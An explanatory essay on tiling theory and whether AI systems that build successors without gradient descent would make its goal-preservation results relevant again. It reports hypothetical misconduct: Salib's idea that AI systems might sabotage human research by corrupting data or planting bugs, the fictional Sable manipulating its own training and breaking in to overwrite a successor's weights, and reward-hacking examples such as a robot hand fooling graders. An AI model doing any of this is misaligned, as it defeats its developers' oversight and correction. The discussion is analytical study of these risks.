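# Would tiling theory matter again once AI systems design successors without gradient descent?

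## Successor systems, trained models and tiling theory

Tiling theory is a small branch of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. It studies when an agent that can rewrite itself, or build another agent, will preserve its goals and way of making decisions in the result. The name comes from geometry. *Tiling agents theory* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares a line of such agents, each very similar to the last, to tiles that repeat across a plane. The founding paper appeared in 2013, years before the first large language models, and assumes that a designer can read the system it is building and state the rule that system follows.

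Developers train present-day AI systems using gradient descent, an automatic procedure that sets billions of numbers inside a network. Nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows, so tiling theory seems to have little bearing on these systems. Whether that could change depends on how AI systems will one day build other AI systems.

A successor is an AI system that another AI system, its predecessor, builds or turns itself into. The two may be one program before and after an edit. As of June 2026, no AI system had yet designed and developed its own successor without people (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*), but AI agents already do parts of the job. In *Athanor* (2026), an agent diagnoses the weaknesses of a base model (a network that has had only its first, general round of training), runs training experiments on it and uses the results to refine the training recipe. In *AutoTrainess*,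 Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave each of their agents one graphics processor, ten hours and four small models to improve, the largest with about four billion weights. With the ready-made tools and workflows they also supplied, the score of one agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 12.13 to 19.58.

All of these predecessors produce their successors by training them. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, defines recursive self-improvement, the usual term for AI that builds better AI, as AI systems helping to train their successors. Predictions of full autonomy also involve training. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on systems that could "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors".

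### Gradient descent with a single weight

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights in the direction that reduces a measured error. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. If the error is the square of the difference between the model's output and the correct one, it equals (2w − 6)². The slope of this error, or how fast it rises as w rises, is 8w − 24. Training starts at w = 1 and subtracts one twentieth of the slope from w at every step.

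| Step | w | Output for input 2 | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 | −16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 | −9.60 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step closes two fifths of the remaining gap, and w settles at 3.

That 3 means "triple the input" only because a person chose the formula "input times w" beforehand. Had that person chosen "input plus w", the same example and the same error measure would have led to w = 4. Both models fit their training data perfectly, but for an input of 10 the first returns 30 and the second returns 14. A language model has billions of weights, and its formula is a long series of simple arithmetic steps that could produce almost any behaviour, depending on the weights. A reader who knows the formula therefore knows very little about which behaviour the training run has produced.

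The goal is also missing from the finished model because the error measure belongs to the training program. Suppose developers train an assistant on questions whose answers human graders mark. A network that gives true answers would score well, but so would one that gives whatever answers the graders will like. If the graders like exactly the true answers in the training data, both networks have the same error. Each step of gradient descent depends only on the error, so the procedure does not favour the honest network. The developers can print out every weight and still not know which of the two they have.

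A trained successor is one whose behaviour comes mainly from weights set by training. In an engineered successor, the designer wrote the decision rule and the goal explicitly, even if some of the parts come from training. A chess program with a hand-written search and a trained position scorer is engineered, because its rule (look ahead and pick the move with the best score) and its goal (checkmate) are both written in the code. A design is legible if its designer can tell from it what rule the system follows and why it acts, and opaque otherwise.

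### Tiling and Vingean reflection

A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its future self or its successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes this in terms of trust, where one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Any claim about tiling or trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

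Suppose a program schedules a delivery fleet and aims to have as few late parcels as possible. Its owners have added a curfew, so that no van drives after ten at night. If the program can edit its own code, it judges each edit by its present goal. It rejects an edit that would make it minimise fuel costs instead, because more parcels would be late, so the goal tiles, meaning that it carries over to the edited program. The curfew doesn't tile, because fewer parcels would be late without it and the program therefore deletes it.

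Demski and colleagues worry about results like the loss of the curfew, and they want safeguards that a capable system has no motive to remove. They also think it generally implausible that a desirable property tiles in isolation. In the example, the goal survived because the program judges edits by their consequences for that goal, and this way of judging edits would have to tile too.

Approving a successor is harder when it is smarter than its predecessor, as it is usually meant to be. If the scheduler could work out in advance every route its successor would choose, it would already be as good a scheduler, so it has to approve the design without knowing the particular actions. Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means trusting a successor by reasoning about its design in general. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on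 alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make against him, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they could conclude that its search was aimed at winning and was a sensible way to do so.

### The picture in the 2013 paper

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, turned this kind of approval into mathematics. Their basic setting is formal logic. The predecessor has a goal, G, and one of the things it can do is build another agent. The candidate successor runs on a fixed rule: it takes an action only after it has found a proof that the action achieves G. (The full version also allows actions that change nothing of importance.) The predecessor inspects this rule and tries to reason as follows:

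1. For every action a, if the successor takes a, then the successor has a proof that a achieves G.
2. Whatever the successor has proved is true.
3. Therefore, for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a achieves G.

The predecessor can establish line 1 from the successor's design, for instance by seeing that its motors switch on only when a proof checker has accepted a valid proof. It doesn't need to simulate the successor or predict any specific action. Arbital states this as a rule of the theory: a predecessor should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logical expressions for "every" and "some". The predecessor approves the successor if and only if the reasoning reaches line 3. Line 2 is the hard part, because Löb's theorem limits what a proof system can prove about its own proofs.

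Yudkowsky's reason for using proofs was that an AI system may modify itself many times, and if each modification carries an independent chance of catastrophe, the chances accumulate. A valid proof from true axioms adds no such chance. He used this to argue for something like mathematical reasoning in certain kinds of self-modification, at certain stages of development, and said he had no hope of absolute safety.

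### Why a trained successor falls outside it

A predecessor in the same position that trains its successor chooses the data, the objective (the error that training is to reduce) and the architecture (the formula into which the weights go). The tools that Yu and colleagues built for their agents cover planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. They don't cover writing the successor's decision rule, and could hardly do so, since training produces that rule. Line 1 therefore has no support, because the predecessor can't know from its own design work that any sentence of the form "the successor acts only if..." is true.

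A trained network's weights are a definite program, and theorems about such programs exist, so a predecessor with access to all the weights could look for one. But the 2013 argument concerns programs that act on proofs. A trained network has no proof checker between its reasoning and its output unless someone installs one, so even a complete description of the network would not make line 1 true.

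The predecessor can sample its successor's behaviour by running a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly or fully trained network, on test problems and looking at the scores. A thousand good answers are decent evidence about the next answer to a similar question, but they do not establish a claim about every action the successor might take. The evidence is weakest where a more capable successor meets situations unlike anything in the tests. Even a fully legible predecessor that trains its successor ends up in the same position as human developers now, with a file of numbers and some test results.

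More recent work covers a wider range of systems. Demski and colleagues explicitly have in mind systems that might modify their own neural weights, and their 2025 theorems concern agents that maximise expected utility without searching for proofs. However, these theorems apply to a trained network only if it is such an agent, and the network's designer cannot tell that from the training procedure.

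### Three meanings of "applies"

People can mean quite different things when they say tiling theory applies to an AI system, and whether the theory would matter again depends largely on which they mean.

On the strict reading, the theorems' assumptions must hold for the system, so that their conclusions follow. Trained networks fail this test, for the reasons just given, but an engineered successor could fail it too. Yudkowsky himself called the 2013 paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". In *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on Vingean reflection by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said that real-world agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. An AI system could write out its successor's rule and goal in full and still build something that no existing theorem covers.

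On a looser reading, the theorems need only roughly guide design, as an idealisation guides engineering. Yudkowsky compared this to chess. He argued that a recipe for perfect play with infinite computing power is very far from Deep Blue, but that someone who could not state that recipe would be too confused about the game to build a real chess program. MIRI likewise hoped that work on proofs would yield insights for more realistic settings. So far this is mostly a hope, and Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can give significant practical advice.

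A commenter on the 2013 draft objected that a self-improving AI can be modelled in many ways, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that changes the weights of its heuristics according to which ones win more games, and asked why the proof-based model should be the relevant one. Yudkowsky replied that any formal model is a start, because it lets researchers say exactly what the model cannot do, and that he would welcome a paper on a self-replicating economy with stable prices for the same reason. This is a fair defence of doing the work, but it doesn't make the proof-based model any more likely to be the relevant one. The AI that developers went on to build looks much more like the chess program than the proof-searching agent.

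On the weakest reading, tiling theory matters wherever the problem it studies arises, even if its theorems do not apply. A predecessor that trains its successor still has to decide whether to trust it, without being able to foresee what it will do. Demski and colleagues also include the case of people deciding whether they can trust an AI system they are about to build. In this sense tiling theory already applies, with or without gradient descent. But the existence of a problem is no evidence that the available mathematics helps with it. Anyone who expects tiling theory to matter again because AI systems change how they build successors must have in mind the strict reading, or at least the one about guidance.

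According to the argument that tiling theory will matter again, capable AI systems will at some point stop training opaque successors by gradient descent and start engineering legible ones. The theory's formal results would then apply to the successors they build.

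## The case that tiling theory will apply again

No single work seems to make this argument in full. The version below is reconstructed from pieces that several writers published, mostly for other purposes.

1. Capable AI systems will be able to design minds without training them.
2. They will prefer to do so, because a system that trains its successor risks giving it different goals, just as human developers do now.
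3. They will understand what they design, so their successors will be legible to them.
4. Each successor will have a goal and a decision rule that its designer wrote down.
5. Formal results about goal preservation will then limit which successors a predecessor can approve.

The conclusion needs all five premises, although human orders could replace the preference in premise 2. Saying that an AI system prefers or fears something means only that it acts as if it did.

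### Seed AI

Premise 1 is older than tiling theory. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky's best guess was that machines would overtake people through seed AI, a small, clean program that understands its own source code well enough to improve it, and whose improved version then does the same. No approach to AI, including neural networks, worked well at the time, so it was reasonable to think that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. The 2013 tiling paper fits this picture because its predecessor and successor are both programs whose rule someone can state.

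A seed AI could learn from data and reason with probabilities. It need not be written entirely by hand. Its designer only has to understand intelligence well enough not to leave the whole job to a search procedure such as gradient descent.

Deep learning then produced capable systems without that understanding, so seed AI has done badly as a forecast of how people would build the first such systems. The argument for tiling theory's return is that a trained network might still write a seed AI, one generation later than expected. However, self-improvement is easier to start in a clean program than in a huge opaque network, so a trained system might become very powerful, and very dangerous, long before it can redesign itself.

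Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still think such a transition is possible. The page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* in the online supplement to their 2025 book predicts that AI systems will eventually be able to change themselves freely. They might learn to understand and edit their own weights, an AI based on gradient descent might work out how to make "a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself", or something else might happen. Only the second possibility is the transition, and it would support premise 3 as well as premise 1. The page gives no odds for it. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, also expects that AI without the defects of trained networks is possible in principle, but calls this a long-term hope that is not realistic for near-term systems.

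People tried for decades to write general intelligence by hand and failed. A more capable AI system might succeed if they failed because human designers have little working memory and little time. But if general intelligence has no compact description, a more capable designer will not find one either. Nobody knows how much ability the job would take, or whether trained models share the human limits. Premise 1 is plausible for a sufficiently capable system, but that leaves open when such a system would arrive.

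### Why a predecessor might avoid training

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems with goals would generally try to protect those goals from change. The delivery scheduler in Section 1 did this when it refused to minimise fuel costs, because it judged the change by the goal it already had. MIRI applies this argument to human developers who try to give an AI a new goal, but the argument holds equally when the AI is about to train its own replacement.

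Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has worked this out in the most detail. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI that could build one. In his example, developers have trained a system, AI1, to make paper clips, and AI1 is thinking about creating a more capable system, AI2.

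AI1 seems to have an advantage over human developers because it can copy its objective function (the code that scored its performance in training), whereas people can't say exactly what they want. However, if that function credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, an AI2 with a copy of it will compete with AI1 for the same metal. AI1 can avoid this by having one function, stored in one place, score both systems.

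But AI1 may not care about its objective function. In training it earned reward whenever it bent metal into a paper clip, and it may have come to value the bending. AI2, trained on the same function, might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would make more paper clips, so it would be an improvement by the objective function, but a disaster for AI1 if AI1 values bending. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The honest and flattering networks in Section 1 had the same problem, because both fitted the same error measure.

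Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up one key, and rewarded it only for opened chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased the reward. The researchers then moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, and it still collected all of them before opening the last chest. The experiment shows that the failure happens, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it would happen to a predecessor that is far better at training networks than the researchers were.

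AI1 could solve its problem by finding its real goal among its own weights and making AI2 pursue it. But the goal is spread over billions of numbers, and AI1 can't find it there any more easily than people can. AI1 might also train in small steps and stop as soon as the goal begins to drift. Salib doubts this would work unless the system had already solved interpretability, the problem of reading a network's workings from its weights. Once the goal has changed, the system has no reason to restore the old one.

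Up to this point he supports premise 2, but he draws a different conclusion, that a system in this position would wait. He compares the abilities to recognise the danger of a more capable AI, to build one, and to align one. Most people can follow the argument about danger, a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He expects AI systems to acquire these abilities in the same order, and so predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

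Salib considers two alternatives to further training, exact copies and faster hardware. A copy has the same goal word for word, but if that goal is "maximise the metal that AI1 bends", the copy competes with the original. Large groups of copies might also behave in ways that no member intends, as companies and governments do. Faster hardware is safer, but it might require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice.

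A predecessor could also engineer its successor. He allows for this when he notes that an AI's goals are hard to read in present machine learning but would not be in every possible AI. By his own ranking, though, this option would come late, because engineering a more capable system with the right goal is one way of solving alignment. Until then, a predecessor could only train a successor or wait.

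His argument also applies to fewer systems than premise 2 needs. He excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI but that have no awareness of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested look more like these tools than like AI1, because they train models that people give them, towards scores that people chose. A system that doesn't care whether its goals survive has no reason to delay building a successor, so it may well build one before the cautious systems do.

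Even a system that does care has other ways to deal with the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI made by a company called Galvanic. The video channel AI in Context quotes the relevant passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable knows that Galvanic will run more gradient descent on it the next day. While solving mathematics problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future versions to have more often, so that training reinforces them along with the solutions. When Galvanic later trains a smaller model from Sable, copies of Sable break in and overwrite the finished weights with the ones they want. Sable also experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but otherwise impaired, so that they follow orders.

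In AI in Context's retelling, Sable instead fine-tunes its own weights, giving itself another round of training. The story isn't evidence about what AI systems will do, but it shows that two prominent believers in the danger of misaligned successors can imagine an AI that protects its goals by steering the training, or by keeping its successors weak, without ever designing a legible successor.

### The choice in numbers

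Premise 2 is easier to judge as a choice between options. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a trained successor would be worth 10 to its predecessor if it shared the predecessor's goal, and nothing if it did not, and that the chance of a shared goal is 0.3. An engineered successor is less capable and worth only 6, but has a 0.9 chance of sharing the goal. The expected values are

- trained: 0.3 × 10 = 3
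- engineered: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

and the predecessor should engineer. It would train instead if it could raise the trained successor's chance of sharing the goal above 0.54, which is where 10 times the chance overtakes 5.4. So premise 2 needs training to be unreliable in the hands of the predecessor, and not just in the hands of people today.

Now suppose that engineering takes longer, and that the successor loses a tenth of its remaining value with each month of delay. After five months the engineered successor is worth 5.4 × 0.9⁵, or about 3.2, which is still more than the trained successor's 3. After six months it is worth about 2.9, so training is the better choice.

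The predecessor can also carry on without a successor, as Salib expects. If that is worth 4, it is better than training but not better than quick engineering. Finally, suppose a rival is training its own successor, and a predecessor that does not train one has a 50% chance of falling so far behind that whatever it does is worth nothing.

| Situation | Train | Engineer | Carry on alone |
|---|---|---|---|
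| No delay, no rival | **3.0** | **5.4** | **4.0** |
| Engineering takes six months | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Even chance of losing to a rival that trains | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

If delay is the only drawback of engineering a successor, the system will choose Salib's pause, because a slow engineering project is worse than no successor at all. Competition with a rival gives it a reason to return to training. With these numbers, training is better than engineering once the chance of losing to the rival passes 44 per cent, even if engineering takes no extra time.

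Human developers face a similar race, and Salib thinks it may explain why they continue to build more capable AI despite the risks. He gives reasons why AI systems might escape it. They may be able to prove that they will keep an agreement by showing each other their code. An AI whose opponent is an exact copy of itself can partly infer what the opponent will do. And at first, only a handful of systems, perhaps just one, may be able to improve themselves. But Salib acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other side can understand it. Two opaque networks can swap weights and learn very little about each other's plans, so sharing code is most useful to systems that are already legible.

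An agreement among AI systems would not bind the people who build them, either. Salib suggests that the systems might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, partly because developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. If the systems don't or can't do this, developers will keep training new models, and the bottom row of the table applies. Premise 2 therefore requires a predecessor that has goals of its own, doubts its ability to pass them on through training, and is under no pressure to hurry. Very few of the AI systems that companies would pay for seem likely to meet the last condition.

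### Writing down the goal

The 0.9 figure for the engineered successor depends on the assumption that the predecessor can write down its goal. If the chance that the successor has the right goal falls to 0.5, engineering is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 and no longer has an advantage over training.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this could go wrong. It describes the problem of robust delegation, in which an agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that will reliably pursue the agent's goals. In one sense the first agent has all the power, because it decides exactly what to build, but in another sense the successor does, because it is much more intelligent. The paper compares this to a royal succession, or to setting up an organisation that will not lose sight of its purpose. One difficulty is that an agent may not fully understand itself, and if it cannot specify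 exactly what it wants, it will struggle to guarantee that a successor will help.

This is a problem for premise 4, because the first predecessor to engineer a successor would presumably be a trained network. Salib's AI1 has a goal it cannot find in its own weights. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a messier case, in which a trained AI has several strange, conflicting drives and settles the conflicts using whatever other drives govern its behaviour while it reflects. Such a system might start with something like curiosity and decide on reflection to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. The goal it writes into its successor would then result from that reflection, and could be quite different from its original drives.

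Tiling theorems don't cover that step, since they assume a predecessor that already has a definite goal and decision rule. On the strict reading of "applies", they could first apply to the handover from the first engineered system to its successor. A handover that satisfied the theorems would also preserve whatever goal that first system had. The supplement argues that an AI corrects only what it considers a flaw, so an AI that does not care about human welfare has no reason to build that concern into a successor.

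Small errors in the written goal matter too. Demski and Garrabrant point to Goodhart's law, which in their setting means that strong optimisation magnifies slight differences between the stated goal and the intended one. Suppose the paper-clip system writes "maximise the number of bent pieces of metal" when it values only bent pieces that hold paper. A weak successor would probably make ordinary clips anyway. A powerful one would make billions of whichever bent piece is easiest to produce. This would happen even though the design was perfectly legible and the successor followed its rule exactly.

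Premise 3 looks easier, since the argument only needs the successor to be legible to the AI that designs it. People might still find the design as hard to follow as a file of weights. Tiling theory could then describe what one AI can establish about another without giving people any assurance.

### What the theorems would rule out

Premise 5 holds that formal results are useful once a predecessor has engineered a successor and stated its goal correctly. One reason is Yudkowsky's point that risk accumulates. If the goal has an independent 0.9 chance of surviving each generation, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An engineered successor at least gives a predecessor something definite to prove things about.

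A predecessor could also use the results to predict, before running a successor, which features of its design will last. Quantilization, for example, is a method for making an agent less extreme. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that are safe on average and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 per cent of them, rather than taking the action that scores best. This limits the harm when a high score is a mistake, because the agent is unlikely to pick the action with the most inflated score. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization tiles, since such an agent has no special reason to keep the method when it improves itself or builds another agent. A predecessor that wanted the caution to last would have to reject the design or add something that gives later generations a reason to keep it.

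They see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals the same over time, so the constraint would also apply to self-modification. In 2019, however, they wrote that results on trusting a smarter successor covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome and then stop. The 2025 work on expected-utility maximisers goes further, but there are still few theorems that would fit the design an AI system had in mind at the transition. Premise 5 partly depends on people or AI systems having proved better ones by then.

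### A transition on human orders

People could bring about the transition themselves. In 2023, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that developers should build powerful AI that provably meets requirements written by humans. Trained networks would still discover how to do a task, but AI tools would then extract what a network had learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets the requirements. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check, so people could use a simple program to check proofs from an AI they do not trust. The plan depends on extracting programs from large networks, which is itself a research problem.

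A related proposal from 2024, by David Dalrymple and others, is called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the model is right. Developers could keep a trained network and check what it proposes to do, so the approach doesn't require an engineered successor. As of 2026, neither proposal has replaced ordinary training.

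If humans ordered an AI system to engineer its successors, the system would not need to prefer engineering, but the calculations in the table would change little. A company that gives up 40% of a system's value for a readable design still has to worry about a competitor that doesn't. The people giving the orders also have to write the specification. MIRI regards human values as too complex to specify exactly, and warns that an AI given only some of them may violate the rest. A narrow requirement, such as that a pump controller must never let the pressure exceed a set limit, is much easier to state.

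Tiling theory is of little use for verified programs of that narrow kind, since a pump controller does not build other controllers. The theory would apply to the human-ordered version only if people let a verified system design its own replacement. They would then have to write into the specification that the replacement must meet the same specification and apply it to any replacement it designs in turn.

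## The case that successors will still be trained

The opposing view is that capable AI systems will train their successors, for much the same reasons that people train AI systems today. People who hold this view don't usually deny that an AI could engineer a successor, but they doubt that it would be worth the effort or that the result would contain much less learning. Most are arguing about how quickly AI will improve or whether a simple program could be intelligent, and few have tiling theory in mind, but their arguments still count against premises 1 and 2.

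### The record of hand-built knowledge

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reviewed seventy years of AI research and described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into a program, which helped until a general method that could use more computing power overtook it. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. Sutton concluded that researchers should give programs methods for making discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

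The expert systems of the 1980s fit his account. Programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as definitions and rules, but in the 1990s numerical methods that learned from data did better at language and vision. An AI that wrote a mind by hand might be making the same mistake, even if it were a better programmer than they were.

But Sutton recommended search as well as learning. People wrote Deep Blue's search, and the program was legible. His history is therefore strong evidence against writing down what a system knows, but much weaker evidence against writing down its decision rule. The designers who lost were also all human, and their abilities stayed roughly constant while computers got faster, whereas an AI designer can improve as computing power grows. An AI that uses a year of computing time to work on its successor's code might be the kind of general method that Sutton favoured.

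### Learning about a complicated world

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, discusses the hope of writing a beautiful algorithm for intelligence that is safe because its designers understand it. Wyeth, who calls the essay intuitive speculation with some mathematical support, accepts that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists. But Wyeth argues that the algorithm would learn and modify itself, and "eventually it looks like noise".

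The first piece of evidence is present-day language models. The code that trains and runs them is fairly simple, but the trained networks are complicated. A commenter on Wyeth's post asks whether a general AI's source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If so, it would need a vast number of them and would be far too complicated to read. Otherwise, the code would have to be an algorithm that learns such facts itself. That algorithm could be simple and readable, but GPT-3, a 2020 language model, also came from a simple, readable algorithm, and nobody could read its 175 billion weights.

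Wyeth also relies on a theorem that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, published in 2006. Roughly, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence here means the length of the shortest program that produces it. The core of the proof is short:

1. Take any predictor, P, that guesses the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s.
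2. Build a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of P's guess. P is wrong every time and never learns the sequence.
3. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of P and an instruction to do the opposite, so the sequence is hardly more complex than P.
4. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. To learn all sequences up to a given complexity, a predictor must be about that complex.

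Suppose P guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit. It gets every digit wrong on the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A second predictor, which guesses 0 first and then always picks the opposite of the last digit, gets that sequence right from the second digit on, but it gets every digit wrong on 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. A predictor that handles both has to be a little longer, and some other sequence will defeat it.

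However, the theorem concerns the worst case, in which events are chosen to defeat a particular predictor. Real events are not chosen this way, so a simple program might predict them well without being able to learn every sequence of a given complexity. The tyre example is more convincing because it concerns facts that a useful system would need.

Wyeth gives two further reasons. The first is that good understanding resembles compression, and a fully compressed file looks random because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it. The second is Blum's speedup theorem, which implies that for some problems, every program that solves them can be replaced by a faster one. Better minds might likewise keep getting more complicated without limit. A commenter objects that the faster programs in the theorem get their speed from tables of answers that no program could have worked out, and that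 there is a fastest program among those that standard mathematics can prove correct. If the commenter is right, the theorem matters little for a predecessor, which can use only designs it can find.

The facts about tyres have to come from learning, but a method other than gradient descent might supply them, and a designer could still write the decision rule by hand. Wyeth thinks that a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably lead to somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms, because the designer could choose more wisely what to optimise. Wyeth is arguing against the belief that a short program is safe because it is short.

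### What a company would give up

The next argument is about money and time. Willison quotes a passage about "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company train the same model with less computing power. A multiplier of 4, for example, cuts the computing needed for training from 100 units to 25. The multipliers build on each other, competitors find them hard to copy, and the speaker quoted expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to discover them by itself in future.

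Suppose a company has found improvements that multiply the efficiency of its AI training by 4, 2 and 1.5. Together they multiply it by 12, so the company's 100 units of computing do the work of 1,200. Now someone invents a way to build AI without training that is three times as efficient as training was before any of these improvements. With the new method, the same computers would do the work of 300 units, so a company that switched would drop to a quarter of its former strength. If the multiplier of 2 came from general improvements that the new method could also use, the company would drop to half.

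AI researchers could widen this gap, because their employers would presumably have them look for more multipliers on the method already in use. But they could also close it, since a company with thousands of AI researchers can have some develop the new method while the rest keep training models, then switch once the new method is ahead. The difficulty of switching is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, particularly when rivals are close behind, but it does not rule out the transition.

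A predecessor would also have less reason to give up training if it could train a successor it trusted. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how this might work. Developers first train a system that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert twelve months. They then ask it to build a system they can trust with twenty-four-month tasks, and so on. The weaker system can supervise the stronger one because many copies of it can work together to grade a single answer. It can also test the stronger system with forecasting questions about past events whose outcomes only the weaker system knows. Each predecessor has to align only a slightly more capable successor, and might do so with the same training recipe that people used.

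In the invented example in Section 2, training became the better choice once the chance of a shared goal passed 0.54. Ten small steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is just enough. Ten steps at the 0.9 per generation assumed in Section 2 would fall short. The hope in the post is that the steps become more reliable along the way, since a system that follows instructions well can help build one that follows them better. A commenter replies that training is only as good as its reward, and recalls a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was holding a ball because human graders could not tell the difference. A predecessor that grades its successor's alignment research could make the same mistake with much more at stake.

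### Christiano's reply to Soares

In 2022, Soares defended MIRI's long-standing interest in self-improving AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, replied that improving AI is just one of the jobs people do. If AI systems become about as good as people at most jobs, they should become good at AI research at roughly the same time. Christiano guessed that AI would be superhuman at 15 to 60 per cent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, and admitted that he had made up the range.

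In his older writing, Yudkowsky argued that people have a visual cortex for seeing but no "codic cortex" for programming, so an AI with the equivalent of one might be far better at rewriting itself than at other things. Christiano answered that the AI systems that actually write code learn to do it in styles and with tools similar to people's. He expected AI systems that do research to work in a rather dumb way, trying many things and taking small steps.

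He also made a prediction. He gave a probability of perhaps 50 per cent that, in retrospect, a reasonable judge would put a significant majority of AI progress into these categories:

- larger networks
- better data and better error measures
- better architectures and better optimisation, with steady gains
- cleverer ways to combine trained models into large teams

All four keep training, so a world in which they account for most progress is one in which successors are trained.

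Soares's median guess was that some self-modification would be involved, but he did not claim that the first powerful systems would redesign themselves. He did expect abilities to appear suddenly at certain thresholds. Scientists often struggle with a problem for years and then understand it all at once, and the step from chimpanzees to humans opened up every science in a very short time. Another participant suggested that an AI with expert knowledge of neuroscience, chip design and network theory could combine them into designs that no human specialist would reach. Christiano thought that AI systems would speed up such work slightly at first and radically only later.

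The two disagreed less about the distant future. Christiano said that AI systems would certainly build very different kinds of system eventually, but argued that they would first spend a significant period mostly building more of the same. His reply is therefore a strong objection to expecting the transition as soon as AI can do AI research, but a weak one to expecting it several generations later.

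### What AI systems do in 2026

Four years later, there is some evidence about how AI systems do AI research. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

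Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The figures still show a very large gain in one year on the same task. But the task is to make training faster, so a model with a better alternative to gradient descent could not have shown it here.

The most autonomous research in Anthropic's account also concerns training. Agents based on Claude investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment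 themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Abandoning gradient descent would be a choice of research direction, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. Anthropic tested a smaller version of this ability on 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. The models were given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step was better than the person's. The best model's step was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' steps were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models have improved at redirecting stuck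 investigations, but this is still far from inventing a new method of building AI systems.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by September 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure comes from an index that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages. "Leads" is the fourth of five levels of AI involvement on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, and more than 90 per cent was at either the fourth level or the third, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

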